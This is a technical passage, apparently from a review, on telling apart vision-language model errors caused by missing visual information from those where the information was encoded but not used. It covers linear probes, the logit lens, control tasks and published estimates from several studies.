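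Studies that filtered only for recognition found smaller gaps. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, measured drops of 12 to 18 percentage points in four LLaVA-type models and 4 points in Qwen2-VL. When asked for someone's spouse or parent, the models often named the person in the picture, so they had recognised the person but not taken the next step. Pictures can also provide clues that a name can't, such as a French team shirt that reveals which language a player speaks.

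In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared answers from text and from images across 14 models. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 30% with text to 19% with images, while GPT-4o's fell only from 77% to 73% and that of two Gemma 3 models didn't fall at all. They attribute the drop to LLaVA-type models recognising the entity too late, after the layers that look up facts. Asking the models to write down what they saw and then answer closed the gap for GPT-4o and several others, but not for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Anyone diagnosing a recent model should therefore measure the gap rather than assume it exists.

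For a single error, such as the one about the moth's native range, the comparison quickly tests whether the model lacks the fact or didn't reach it from the picture. Vo and colleagues use this comparison in an attribution tree with five outcomes. They keep the photograph when they add the name, so only the name changes.

### Who draws the graph

People decide which steps a task has, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that their graphs are complete or describe a model's internal computation. The measured effects of supplying an answer hold even if the graph is wrong, but their interpretation depends on it. If the graph for the traffic question leaves out the step "notice the filter arrow", every error about the arrow counts as an inability to apply the rule.

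The scores also depend on how much of the task the supplied prerequisites complete. One CADET task is to add up several dice, and its prerequisites include counting the pips on each top face, so a model that receives all of them only has to add a few small numbers. Many cognitive steps come at the end of a task, when the least work is left, so part of the rise in their scores from 0.41 to 0.72 may reflect how people divided the tasks into steps. The maze task was an extreme case because every step has the same answer, and supplying the answer to an earlier step would have given away the solution. Hu and colleagues withheld the answers there and marked the path on the image instead.

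### What a written answer replaces

This method also assumes that a model uses a written fact the same way it uses a fact taken from the image. Hu and colleagues tested two of their models with the correct answers in text but no boxes or paths on the image. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.74 when the boxes and paths were included and 0.53 with no help, so most of the benefit came from the text. A model that reads "the light is red" doesn't need the image for the colour. If it then answers correctly, it can apply the rule to a written fact, but it may still fail to apply it to a colour it has to take from the image.

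Letting the model write the text itself can reduce this problem. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model describe each image of a visual puzzle separately and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. On one set of puzzles, LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% from the images alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with descriptions by the stronger GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions used only information it could extract from the images, so at least some of its failures were utilisation failures. The larger gain from GPT-4o's descriptions is consistent with LLaVA-1.5 having misread the images, although better descriptions may also have made the puzzles easier to reason about.

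Supplied text can help even when it is false. On cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 models in CADET did better with wrong answers to the prerequisite questions than with no prerequisites. One possible explanation is that the wrong numbers were often close to the right ones, for instance within 2 of a true value of 5. Another is that a model can work out how to proceed from the questions alone. Hu and colleagues tested the second by supplying the questions without answers, which raised the average for two models from 0.53 to 0.58, about a quarter of the gain from correct answers. Questions without answers are therefore a better baseline for measuring what the answers contribute.

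The effect of a false answer depends on its position and wording. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models, especially open ones, tend to follow relevant text when it contradicts the image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) placed one false sentence at the start of the reasoning that ten open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters write before answering. On questions about photographs that the models normally got right, they answered correctly 50% of the time after the false sentence, compared with 94% after a neutral one. When a written description replaced the photograph, they answered correctly 86% of the time after the false sentence.

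Moving the same sentence into the user's prompt raised one model's rate of correct answers from 17% to 64% and lowered another's from 84% to 37%. CADET puts its answers in the prompt and uses one template, so its resilience scores may not hold for false statements that a model produces in its own reasoning.

A repaired answer also doesn't show whether the original error was a representation failure or a utilisation failure. If writing "the light is red" in the prompt fixes the answer to the traffic question, the model may have failed to represent the colour from the image, or it may have represented the colour but failed to use it.

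## Testing whether the information is inside the model

To find out whether a model encoded the red of the traffic light, a tester can record the model's hidden states while it processes photographs and train a linear probe, a small classifier, to predict the light's colour from those states. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe also predicts the colour correctly for photographs outside its training set, the hidden states contain the colour in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

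### Training a linear probe

The tester first turns the fact into a label with a few possible values, here red, amber or green, and then collects several hundred labelled images. The label must not correlate with something easier to detect. On real traffic lights the red lamp is normally at the top, so a probe could score 100% from the position of the bright spot without any information about colour. The set therefore needs edited photographs with the lamps in other orders.

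Next, the tester runs each image through the model with the same question and saves the hidden states. In LLaVA-1.5, the tester can save them at 34 places: after the encoder, after the connector and after each of the 32 language-model layers. Each place needs its own probe because the model can represent the same fact differently at each one.

The tester also has to choose which tokens to use. They can average all the visual tokens into a single vector (mean pooling), keep only the tokens that cover the lamp, join all the tokens into one long vector, or take the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the first word of its answer.

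The probe itself is a short calculation:

predicted label = the class with the highest value in W h + b

Here h is the hidden state, W holds the weights and b is one constant per class. With three colours and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, W contains 12,288 weights. Training chooses W and b to minimise

−Σ log P(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

where P is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ of image i, obtained by applying a softmax to W hᵢ + b. The second term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. It matters because a hidden state often contains more numbers than there are training images, and a linear classifier can then usually fit any set of labels, even random ones.

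For the same reason, only the score on separate test images counts. If the tester has several photographs of one junction, they must all go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can recognise the junction and repeat the colour it had in training.

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) used this procedure on multiple-choice questions about medical images. At every layer, they fitted a regularised linear classifier to the hidden state of the last input token, using up to 1,000 labelled examples. They chose the regularisation strength, λ, by five-fold cross-validation. They then picked the best layer on a separate validation set, since picking it on the test set would have inflated the score.

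The best layer also varies more between samples than the accuracy does. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues drew three different samples from one benchmark, the best layer of an early LLaVA model was 18, then 16, then 27, while the accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points. A peak at layer 18 is therefore poor evidence that the model computes the answer there.

### Reading hidden states with the logit lens

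The logit lens needs no labels and no training. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 for text-only language models. It applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

word scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(h_ℓ)

U is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the scaling step the model applies just before U. At the last layer, this calculation produces the model's answer. At an earlier layer, it gives the words the model would favour if it skipped the remaining layers. Suppose "red" leads at layer 22 at the last token of the prompt, and "green" overtakes it at layer 28. This would suggest that the colour reached the position where the answer forms and that later layers overrode it.

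A tester can also apply the lens to the lamp's visual token. A low score for "red" there is hard to interpret, because U works on final hidden states and a visual token may represent red along a different direction.

An experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-NeXT suggests that this does happen. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tried to change the model's descriptions by adding vectors to its image tokens. Vectors built from the rows of U for two class names worked no better than random ones, but vectors built from the hidden states of pictures of the two classes did change the descriptions. A linear probe avoids this problem because it learns its directions from examples. Probes on the averaged image tokens of the same model sorted pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, about as well as linear classifiers trained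 on the outputs of dedicated vision models.

### Ruling out a misleading success

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the model encodes. The simplest is luck, which the tester can measure by shuffling the labels among the training images, retraining the probe and repeating this many times. In October 2026, researchers applied this control to 14 vision encoders and a set of 3D objects made of coloured blocks, with 1,000 shuffled retrainings for each probe. A probe on the encoder SigLIP-2 reached an AUC of 0.99 when predicting whether an object had a column above a given height, while 95% of the shuffled retrainings stayed below 0.60. A probe on the same encoder reached 0.56 when predicting whether the object's silhouette was symmetrical, and 95% of the shuffled retrainings stayed below 0.58. Without the control, 0.56 might have been mistaken for a weak signal because it is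 above the chance level of 0.5.

Even with this limit, some useless probes will pass. The main comparison tested six of the encoders on ten tasks, which gave 60 results. If none of the encoders had contained any of the information, about three of those results would still have beaten the limit by chance.

A probe may also work out the fact from traces of the input that any network would pass along. To rule this out, the tester trains the same probe on a model with random weights. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) used this control in *A Failure of Imagination* to study whether a language model that reads drawing code represents the picture the code would produce. Their probes predicted how many rectangles or trapeziums the picture would contain, from 0 to 8. The probes did clearly better on trained models than on random ones, so surface features of the code did not explain the result. To test the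 effect of visual training, Singh and colleagues also compared vision-language models with the text-only models they came from and found almost no difference.

A probe may also memorise its training cases. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with scatter plots whose points could lie at 64 positions on a grid. Each probe predicted the x and y coordinates of one kind of point, such as the red square. For Llama 3.2, the probe's input joined the vectors of all 1,601 patches, giving about two million numbers per image, and there were only 1,200 training images. The researchers trained the probes on 48 positions, which covered every x and every y value, and tested them on the other 16. A probe that had learned to extract x and y separately would pass this test, while one that had only memorised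 the training positions would fail.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a direct measure of memorisation in 2019, called a control task. In their work on text, they gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be class 3 and "ran" always class 7. These labels carry no meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Unlike shuffled labels, they stay consistent between training and test data, so memorising pays off. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

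selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For the traffic light, a tester could give each junction a random colour label and put different photographs of each junction in the training and test sets. Contrary to the earlier rule about junctions, the same ones must appear in both sets, because the control measures how well the probe can memorise labels. If a probe scores 95% on the real colours and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% may reflect the probe's ability to memorise more than the information in the model. A smaller or more strongly regularised probe usually has higher selectivity.

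None of these controls reliably catches a shortcut in the images themselves. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, found one while training probes to predict the colour of node A in a diagram of labelled shapes joined by arrows. The probes were nearly perfect at some patches because they output whatever colour the patch contained, without identifying the node as A. The researchers added an equal number of diagrams without node A, with "absent" as the correct label. The probes then had to detect node A to predict its colour correctly, and the shortcut disappeared.

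### When the probe is too weak

A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. Suppose a hidden state stores the colours of two lamps as separate numbers, +1 for red and −1 for green. Whether the lamps match depends on the product of the two numbers. No weighted sum can compute that product, so a linear probe for "same colour" would fail even though both colours are encoded.

Mean pooling can also hide a fact. If one traffic light is red and another is green, the average may show that both colours are present but not which one applies to the car's lane. Averages worked well for the ImageNet categories because those categories describe the whole picture.

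Each of the 3D objects consists of 10 to 15 blocks in up to 12 colours and is shown from two opposite sides. The task is to give the exact number of blocks of every colour. People were correct 93.3% of the time, the best of 16 models 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B without extended reasoning 3.0%. The table shows how often different probes recovered all the counts.

| Where the probe was applied | Kind of probe | Training objects | All counts correct |
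|---|---|---|---|
| 14 vision encoders | Linear, averaged patches | About 80 | 3.5% at most |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after the connector | Linear, averaged tokens | 900 | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after the connector | Attention probe, separate tokens | 200 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after the connector | Attention probe, separate tokens | 400 | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after the connector | Attention probe, separate tokens | 800 | 65.0% |

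A tester who looked only at the first row would have diagnosed a representation failure. The attention probe learns which tokens to use before combining them, so it can keep track of separate blocks. Its score was still rising at 800 objects, so 65.0% is not an upper limit on what the tokens contain.

The larger probe raises the problem of capacity again. Its first step alone has about 1.3 million weights (5,120 × 256), and its later steps are non-linear, so the probe may do much of the counting itself. Its success shows that the visual tokens contain enough information to work out the counts, but not that any token stores a finished count.

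A separate experiment supports the same conclusion without a probe. Researchers fine-tuned only the language model of Qwen3.5-27B on the 800 objects, leaving the encoder and connector unchanged, and the share of exact counts rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. The visual tokens evidently already contained enough information, so the original errors were mostly utilisation failures.

Comparing models of different sizes supports the same conclusion. Probe scores for simple quantities, such as the number of different colours, hardly changed from the smallest to the largest Qwen3.5 encoders, but the complete model's accuracy at counting colours rose by 39 points between the 0.8-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions.

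### Following a fact from the picture to the question

A tester can place probes at several points in a model to look for the stage where a fact becomes hard to extract. Tartaglini and colleagues did this for the scatter plots, using three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table compares the accuracy of the models' own answers about a point's position with that of the probes.

| Model | Model's own answers correct | Probes in the vision encoder | Probes in the language model |
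|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 63.9% | 100% | Rise after the first cross-attention layer but stay below the encoder |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 41.9% | 100% | Drop sharply and don't recover |
| InternVL3 14B | 91.5% | 100% | Stay relatively high |

The encoders had clearly kept the positions, including those of points that the models later got wrong. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the handover from the vision encoder to the language model. Of the three models, the one with the best language-side probe results also gives the best answers, which fits this conclusion.

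However, the two kinds of probe had different inputs. The encoder probe received every patch in a fixed order, so once it detects a red square in a patch, the patch's position in that order gives the coordinates. The language-side probe received the tokens of the prompt. A low score there may mean that the connector preserved the coordinates but they had not yet moved from the image to the words. Running the encoder probe on an untrained encoder would also be useful, because points on a white background are easy to locate even in raw pixels.

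Not all models have this weakness. On the same position task, GPT-5 answered 100% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 99.6%. Both models have since had successors.

Yoshida and colleagues found that some information in diagrams was hard to extract from the image but easy to extract from the question. They drew diagrams of five nodes and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about eleven properties. It did well at counting arrows (83.8%, where chance is 20%) and at telling whether two nodes were connected (81.2%, where chance is 50%). It scored close to the 50% chance level on the direction of an arrow (53.9%) and on whether a path led from one node to another through several arrows (55.9%).

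Probes on single image patches extracted the properties of nodes, mostly at patches near the node, and total counts at nearly every patch, including empty background. For the properties of arrows they stayed near chance, even though each layer was scored by its best patch, which favours the probe. On 200 diagrams with two possible answers, a probe that only guesses would average 50%, but the best of 200 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. A best-patch score near chance therefore gives no sign that the patches contain the information about arrows.

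The result changed at the question tokens that named the two nodes. There, the probes' accuracy rose sharply for most properties, and the direction of the arrow became decodable. The question doesn't state the direction, so it must have come from the image tokens, probably from several of them together. Since the image tokens can't depend on the question, nothing marks the arrow between A and B as the important one until the question names those nodes. A tester who probed only single patches would have wrongly concluded that the model never encoded the direction.

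The model still answered at chance level. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and assuming that it does is the opposite error to the one with the blocks. The probe can rely on a direction in the hidden states that later layers don't use, and only an intervention on those states can test whether they use it. For paths through several arrows, the evidence that the hidden states contain the information is also weaker, because the probes performed only slightly above chance.

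### Comparing a probe with the model's own answers

A probe that is more accurate than the model it reads from does not necessarily show that the model represented the correct answer internally but failed to give it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues draw roughly that conclusion because, on medical questions, their probes were more accurate than the models' written answers on all three main benchmarks. The table shows the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column shows the probe's accuracy after the researchers retrained it with a black image in place of every picture.

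| Benchmark | Model's own answers | Probe | Probe with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 58.6% | 86.2% | Not tested |
| SLAKE (mixed radiology) | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% |

The comparison favours the probe because it learned from up to 1,000 answered questions from the same benchmark, while the model received none. On VQA-RAD, a probe given blank pictures scored within about a point of the model given the real ones. Real pictures raised the probe's score by 7 points on VQA-RAD and 16 on SLAKE. These gains estimate the visual information the probe extracted better than its total accuracy does. Using mismatched pictures instead of blank ones gave similar results.

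Some of what the probe learned was also specific to one benchmark. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, a probe trained on PATH-VQA scored 83.8% on that benchmark but only 52.9% on VQA-RAD, where a probe trained on VQA-RAD scored 73.0%. If the PATH-VQA probe had learned a general signal for "the correct answer is yes", it should have transferred better.

Probes are trained on benchmark examples, so a fairer comparison trains the model on them too. Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each benchmark's full training set, then trained probes on 1,000 of the same examples. The probes still averaged 84.7% on SLAKE, compared with 79.5% for the models' own answers, and 70.3% compared with 59.5% on VQA-RAD. On PATH-VQA, which had shown by far the largest gap, the fine-tuned models' answers matched the probes. Much of that gap may therefore have come from training on the benchmark's questions.

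The researchers also read 300 responses and found cases where the model was right and the probe was wrong. One model correctly answered yes to a question about a slide of lung tissue, writing that the slide clearly showed lung, but the probe predicted no. In another case, a model described thickened walls and scarring in a heart and correctly concluded that the picture showed heart failure, and the probe again predicted no.

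Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a linear probe on one layer can't extract such answers. But a small non-linear probe wasn't generally better. It changed the average accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9% for Llama 3.2 and from 81.4% to 81.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Another possible explanation is that the probe read the last input token, which contains only what the model had computed before it began to write. In both cases the model described the picture before choosing an answer, so it could use its own description and attend to the image again.

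A model can also answer yes/no questions correctly by luck, and a few examples don't show how often probes miss information that a model uses. They do show why a tester should compare the probe's result with the model's answer on each question. A probe alone would have pointed to a representation failure on the lung slide, which the model had described correctly.

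## Estimating how many errors occur although the information was encoded

A developer choosing between improving the encoder and training the language model needs to know the share of all errors in which the model had encoded the necessary information. Researchers estimate this share by comparing what they can extract from a model's hidden states with what the same model answers. The estimates vary widely, partly because models and tasks differ and partly because researchers make the comparison in different ways.

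### Circles, lines and two small models

BlindTest, an early example of the comparison, consists of seven simple tasks, such as telling whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models averaged 58% accuracy on these tasks. Accuracy usually improved when the shapes were further apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100% once the circles no longer overlapped, so its earlier errors didn't come from misunderstanding the question.

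The researchers couldn't look inside the commercial models, so they probed two small open ones with 0.5 and 4.2 billion parameters. For each task they averaged the patch vectors of every image and trained a linear classifier, using 8,880 pictures of circles and 4,410 of lines. On new pictures the classifiers were right at least 99.4% of the time, both before and after the connector. The models themselves scored 33% and 38% on line crossings, where guessing gives 33%, and 73% and 84% on circles, where guessing gives 50%.

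For these drawings, nearly all the errors occurred even though the visual tokens contained the answer. The researchers argue that larger models probably have the information too, since even the smallest ones do. That is reasonable for two lines on a white background, but it gives little reason to expect the same for photographs.

### Comparing encoders with the models built on them

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) used six harder tasks and trained a classifier for only one of them, judging which of two objects is closer to the camera. Three of the other tasks require matching a marked point in one image to one of four candidate points in another. To answer from the encoder alone, they chose the candidate whose patch vector was most similar to that of the marked point. They also used simple similarity measures to match art styles and to find the odd one out among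 pictures of 3D objects.

They applied these readouts to four encoders and asked four VLMs, each built on one of the encoders, the same questions. The table shows the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

| Task | Chance | Encoder readout | VLM | VLM with blank image | Minimum share of VLM errors where the readout was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points despite changes in light or viewpoint | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 78% |
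| Matching parts of similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 40% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 30% |
| Depth | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 67% |
| Art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 31% |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the two accuracies. In the first task, the VLM was wrong on 83.0% of the questions and the readout on 18.1%. Even if the VLM also failed on every question that the readout got wrong, the readout was right on the other 64.9% of the questions that make up the VLM's errors, or 78% of those errors. For a single encoder, this minimum ranges from 30% to 78% depending on the task. Some of the readout's correct answers were lucky guesses, especially where its accuracy was low.

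The estimate also depends on the encoder. On matching parts by function, the readout from the encoder SigLIP scored 24.8%, which is no better than chance, so it gives no evidence that the VLM built on SigLIP failed to use encoded information about function. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but its VLM didn't come first on any of them. A developer who ranks encoders by the scores of finished VLMs can therefore discard the one that preserves the most information.

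Fu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. One was that the visual information deteriorates after leaving the encoder. They repeated the readouts after the connector and at the language model's layers for the four tasks where this was practical. The scores mostly held steady until the last layer, where some fell sharply. The information was therefore still present in the language model for these four tasks.

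Another possible cause was the wording of the prompt. The researchers placed 1, 5 or 10 trainable vectors before the prompt and adjusted them on 1,000 examples of each task, leaving the model unchanged. This helped only slightly.

The language model was the remaining possible source of the errors. The researchers fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with 16.7 million adjustable parameters each. Tuning the language model raised accuracy most on most tasks. It also reduced the preference for certain answer letters, which the VLMs had shown with and without an image. In the task about light and viewpoint, tuning the language model reduced the distance between the model's mix of answer letters and the correct mix from 0.494 to 0.121, where 0 means identical. Tuning the connector reduced it only to 0.364, and tuning the encoder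 didn't reduce it.

This is good evidence that the language side limited these models, but two features of the design make the gap look larger. The readout received the positions of the marked points, whereas the VLM had to find the dots and read their letters, which may have caused some of its errors. Fu and colleagues also describe training only the connector of the four VLMs, so the language model had never been adjusted to use images. However, they found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

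### When a blurred object leaves the answer unchanged

A different comparison asks whether the output responds to a change that the encoder has registered. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved:

VSI = KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_σ, q) )

Here f gives the probabilities, x is the original image, x_σ is the blurred image and q is the question. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. In six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, between 40% and 97% of the questions in each benchmark scored below 0.05, meaning the blur hardly affected the output.

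Zhang then took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive in this sense and trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to distinguish the blurred versions from the originals. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71.

The size of that gap is misleading because, with two classes, a probe that guesses is right half the time. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the reported gap is 0.734 − 0.024 = 0.710, but guessing alone would have produced 0.500 − 0.024 = 0.476. Zhang also selected the images for Qwen3-VL-8B's lack of response, which almost guaranteed that its answers would rarely change. The five other models are better evidence, and their answers changed only 6% to 11% of the time.

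A probe for blur also doesn't test whether the model encoded the answer. A slightly blurred red traffic light is still red, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions may be using the image correctly. In at least one case, most of the insensitive answers were correct. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5% on the lowest-scoring fifth of questions and made no errors on the highest-scoring fifth. On MMVP, a benchmark about visual details, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% on the lowest-scoring fifth and 25% on the highest.

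The study therefore shows that changes can reach the encoder without affecting the answer. It doesn't show how many errors happen this way, because that requires probing for the correct answer on the questions the model got wrong.

### A probe based on the ranking of words

Veikherman and colleagues built such a probe, called VELens, for questions like "What is the colour of the traffic light?" They tested it on LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 6,074 ordinary photographs. Annotators had marked the objects in each photograph and listed their attributes. The models chose from 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes, with the options shuffled.

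VELens applies the logit lens at every layer to each visual token inside the object's box, which ranks the whole vocabulary. Because the absolute rank of "red" is hard to interpret in a visual token, the probe uses only its rank relative to the other colours:

s = (competing tokens ranked below the best form of "red") / (all competing tokens)

Each word has four forms, with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space, so the 10 other colours supply 40 competing tokens. If the best form of "red" ranks only 900th in the vocabulary but above 36 of those 40 tokens, the score is 0.9.

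Averaging the scores over the object's visual tokens gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether the colour is present. The regression is trained on annotators' lists of the attributes each object has and lacks. Its input is much smaller than a full hidden state, so it can memorise less.

A separate probe checks whether the model has located the object. Its best version compares how strongly the object's name in the question attends to visual tokens inside and outside the box. VELens counts the evidence as encoded only if both probes succeed.

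Together they reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. For attributes alone, the rank-based probe did better on colour and material (0.94 to 0.97) than on shape (0.91 and 0.87). Veikherman and colleagues suggest that a small patch is enough to show that a table is red or wooden, while its shape depends on its outline. An ordinary linear probe was clearly worse on LLaVA but nearly as good on Qwen, where its AUC for material was the same.

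### From the probe to a share of errors

The simplest estimate is the fraction of errors in which VELens detects the evidence for the correct answer, which is 84.4% for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. This fraction would equal the true share of utilisation failures if the probe never made mistakes.

To allow for mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues derive a lower and an upper bound. They alter each photograph in two ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Adding noise to the object weakens the evidence, and blurring everything around it makes the object stand out. With μ as the true share of utilisation failures, the bounds are

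1 − n / n₋ ≤ μ ≤ d / d₊

Here d is the fraction of errors in which the probe detects the evidence in the original photograph, and n = 1 − d is the fraction in which it doesn't. For the same errors, n₋ is the fraction in which the probe doesn't detect the evidence after the noise is added, and d₊ is the fraction in which it does after the blurring.

Out of every 100 LLaVA errors, the probe finds no evidence of the information in 15.6. Let R be the number of these errors in which the information is really missing. The published lower bound of 77.5% implies that the probe found nothing in about 69% of the noisy versions. If it also finds nothing in at least 69% of the R errors, then 0.69 × R can't exceed 15.6, and R is at most about 22.5. At least 77.5 of the 100 errors must then be utilisation failures.

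The upper bound is calculated similarly. With the surroundings blurred, the probe detected the evidence in 88.8% of LLaVA's errors, which gives an upper bound of 84.4 / 88.8 = 95%. Using the 86.5% detection rate that Veikherman and colleagues report for the unaltered photographs gives 97%. Both bounds rule out very little, because blurring the surroundings hardly changed the detection rate.

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
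|---|---|---|
| Errors with evidence detected | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| No detection after noise, implied by the published lower bound | 69% | 77% |
| Lower bound on utilisation failures | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| Lower bound if the probe wrongly detected evidence in half the cases where it was missing | 69% | 40% |

The last row shows how much depends on one assumption, which Veikherman and colleagues call probe dominance. When the information is missing, the probe must fail to detect it at least as often as in the noisy photographs. For the upper bound, the probe must also detect information that is present at least as often as in the photographs with blurred surroundings. Nobody can check either condition directly, because nobody knows which errors involve missing information.

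The condition behind the lower bound could fail in ordinary photographs. Suppose the model encodes that an object is a banana but loses its colour. The word "yellow" may still rank above the other colours because the visual token resembles "banana", and the probe would count the colour as encoded. Noise can hide the banana as well as its colour, so the noisy photographs may not reveal how often this happens. Photographs of objects in unusual colours would test this better.

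The answer key may also inflate the share of errors counted as utilisation failures. To keep the lists short, the researchers merged similar labels, so that beige counts as white and octagonal as triangular. A model that calls a beige sofa brown is then marked wrong. The probe, trained with beige objects as examples of white, would probably detect white, so a defensible answer would count as a utilisation failure. Checking a sample of the errors by hand would show how common such cases are.

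### Directing the model to the object

If the information is present but unused, making the model attend more to the object should help. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by raising the attention from the question to the visual tokens inside the object's box. At every layer and head, they added 2 to these attention scores before the softmax, which multiplies the weights by about 7.4 before they are rescaled to sum to one.

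This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had detected the evidence and 12% of those in which it hadn't. The diagnosis predicts a difference in this direction, but easier images may also explain part of it, since a large, well-lit object is easier both for the probe to detect and for the model to name once its attention is in the right place.

Some of the 12% were probably utilisation failures that the probe missed, because if the information had been missing in all of those errors, more attention to the object could have corrected them only by luck. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so weak attention to the object can't be the whole explanation. Increasing attention also made 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and it requires a box around the right object, which a user's photograph doesn't come with.

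### Evidence that detail is lost before the language model can use it

Other researchers put the main problem earlier. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that encoders trained to match images with text keep what is easy to describe and lose much of the geometry. The connector then discards more, and reasoning in words can't recover it. They write the total loss as

‖z* − z̃‖ ≤ ε_enc + ε_proj

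where z* is an ideal representation for the task, z̃ is what the language model can recover, and the two terms on the right are the losses in the encoder and the connector.

This inequality sets a maximum, so it doesn't show that the losses are large. The stronger part of the argument is that if two images with different correct answers produce the same vectors, no language model can answer both correctly. MMVP, one of the benchmarks that Zhang used, consists of image pairs that people can easily tell apart but to which CLIP, a widely used encoder, gives almost the same vectors. The probes on coloured blocks likewise found almost no information about whether an object's silhouette was symmetrical.

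How often this loss explains an error is an empirical question, and one of Gao and colleagues' own examples counts against them. They list deciding whether two segments intersect among the tasks that suffer from it, but in BlindTest a linear probe applied after the connector could count line crossings almost perfectly. They also report that longer reasoning in text doesn't fix such failures. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found the same: a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71.6% and the ordinary version 72.8%. This result fits both accounts, because more reasoning wouldn't help if the information were missing and might not help if it were present in a form the language model can't use.

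*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) can reveal both kinds of failure in one task. Models received an image of a square grid of coloured cells and had to write out the colours as numbers. The image always measured 512 × 512 pixels, so grids with more cells had smaller cells. With three colours, GPT-5-mini copied 97% of the 6 × 6 grids perfectly but none of the 9 × 9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash copied 70% of the 12 × 12 grids but none of the 20 × 20 grids.

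The researchers then trained a small convolutional probe on the encoders of two open models. The table gives the percentage of cells the probes got right, where guessing gives 33%.

| Grid | Probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder | Probe on InternVL3.5-8B's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 100% |
| 48 × 48 | 72.3% | 98.8% |
| 64 × 64 | 54.8% | 69.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly for only 35% of the cells in a 12 × 12 grid, although its encoder preserved much denser grids, so the encoder did not cause those errors. At 48 × 48, the encoder clearly limits this probe. The weak spots stay in the same places when the grid size changes. A developer could therefore attribute errors to the language model or the encoder, depending on the grid size tested.

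The 32 × 32 result is a favourable case because every cell fills exactly one 16-pixel patch. Besides seeing the cells, a model writing out a grid has to keep its place in a long list of numbers. The open models' accuracy generally fell towards the right and bottom of the grid, where they had already written more, so some of the errors may be failures to keep track of position.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large language model can make up for a weak encoder. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 62% of the cells right on 12 × 12 grids, far more than the 8-billion-parameter version, which has the same kind of encoder. The two smallest Qwen3-VL models have an encoder that preserves dense grids better (81.6% at 48 × 48), but they give worse answers. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 has a much larger encoder with better probe scores than the 14-billion-parameter version, but its accuracy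 on 12 × 12 grids was lower, at 40% compared with 46%.

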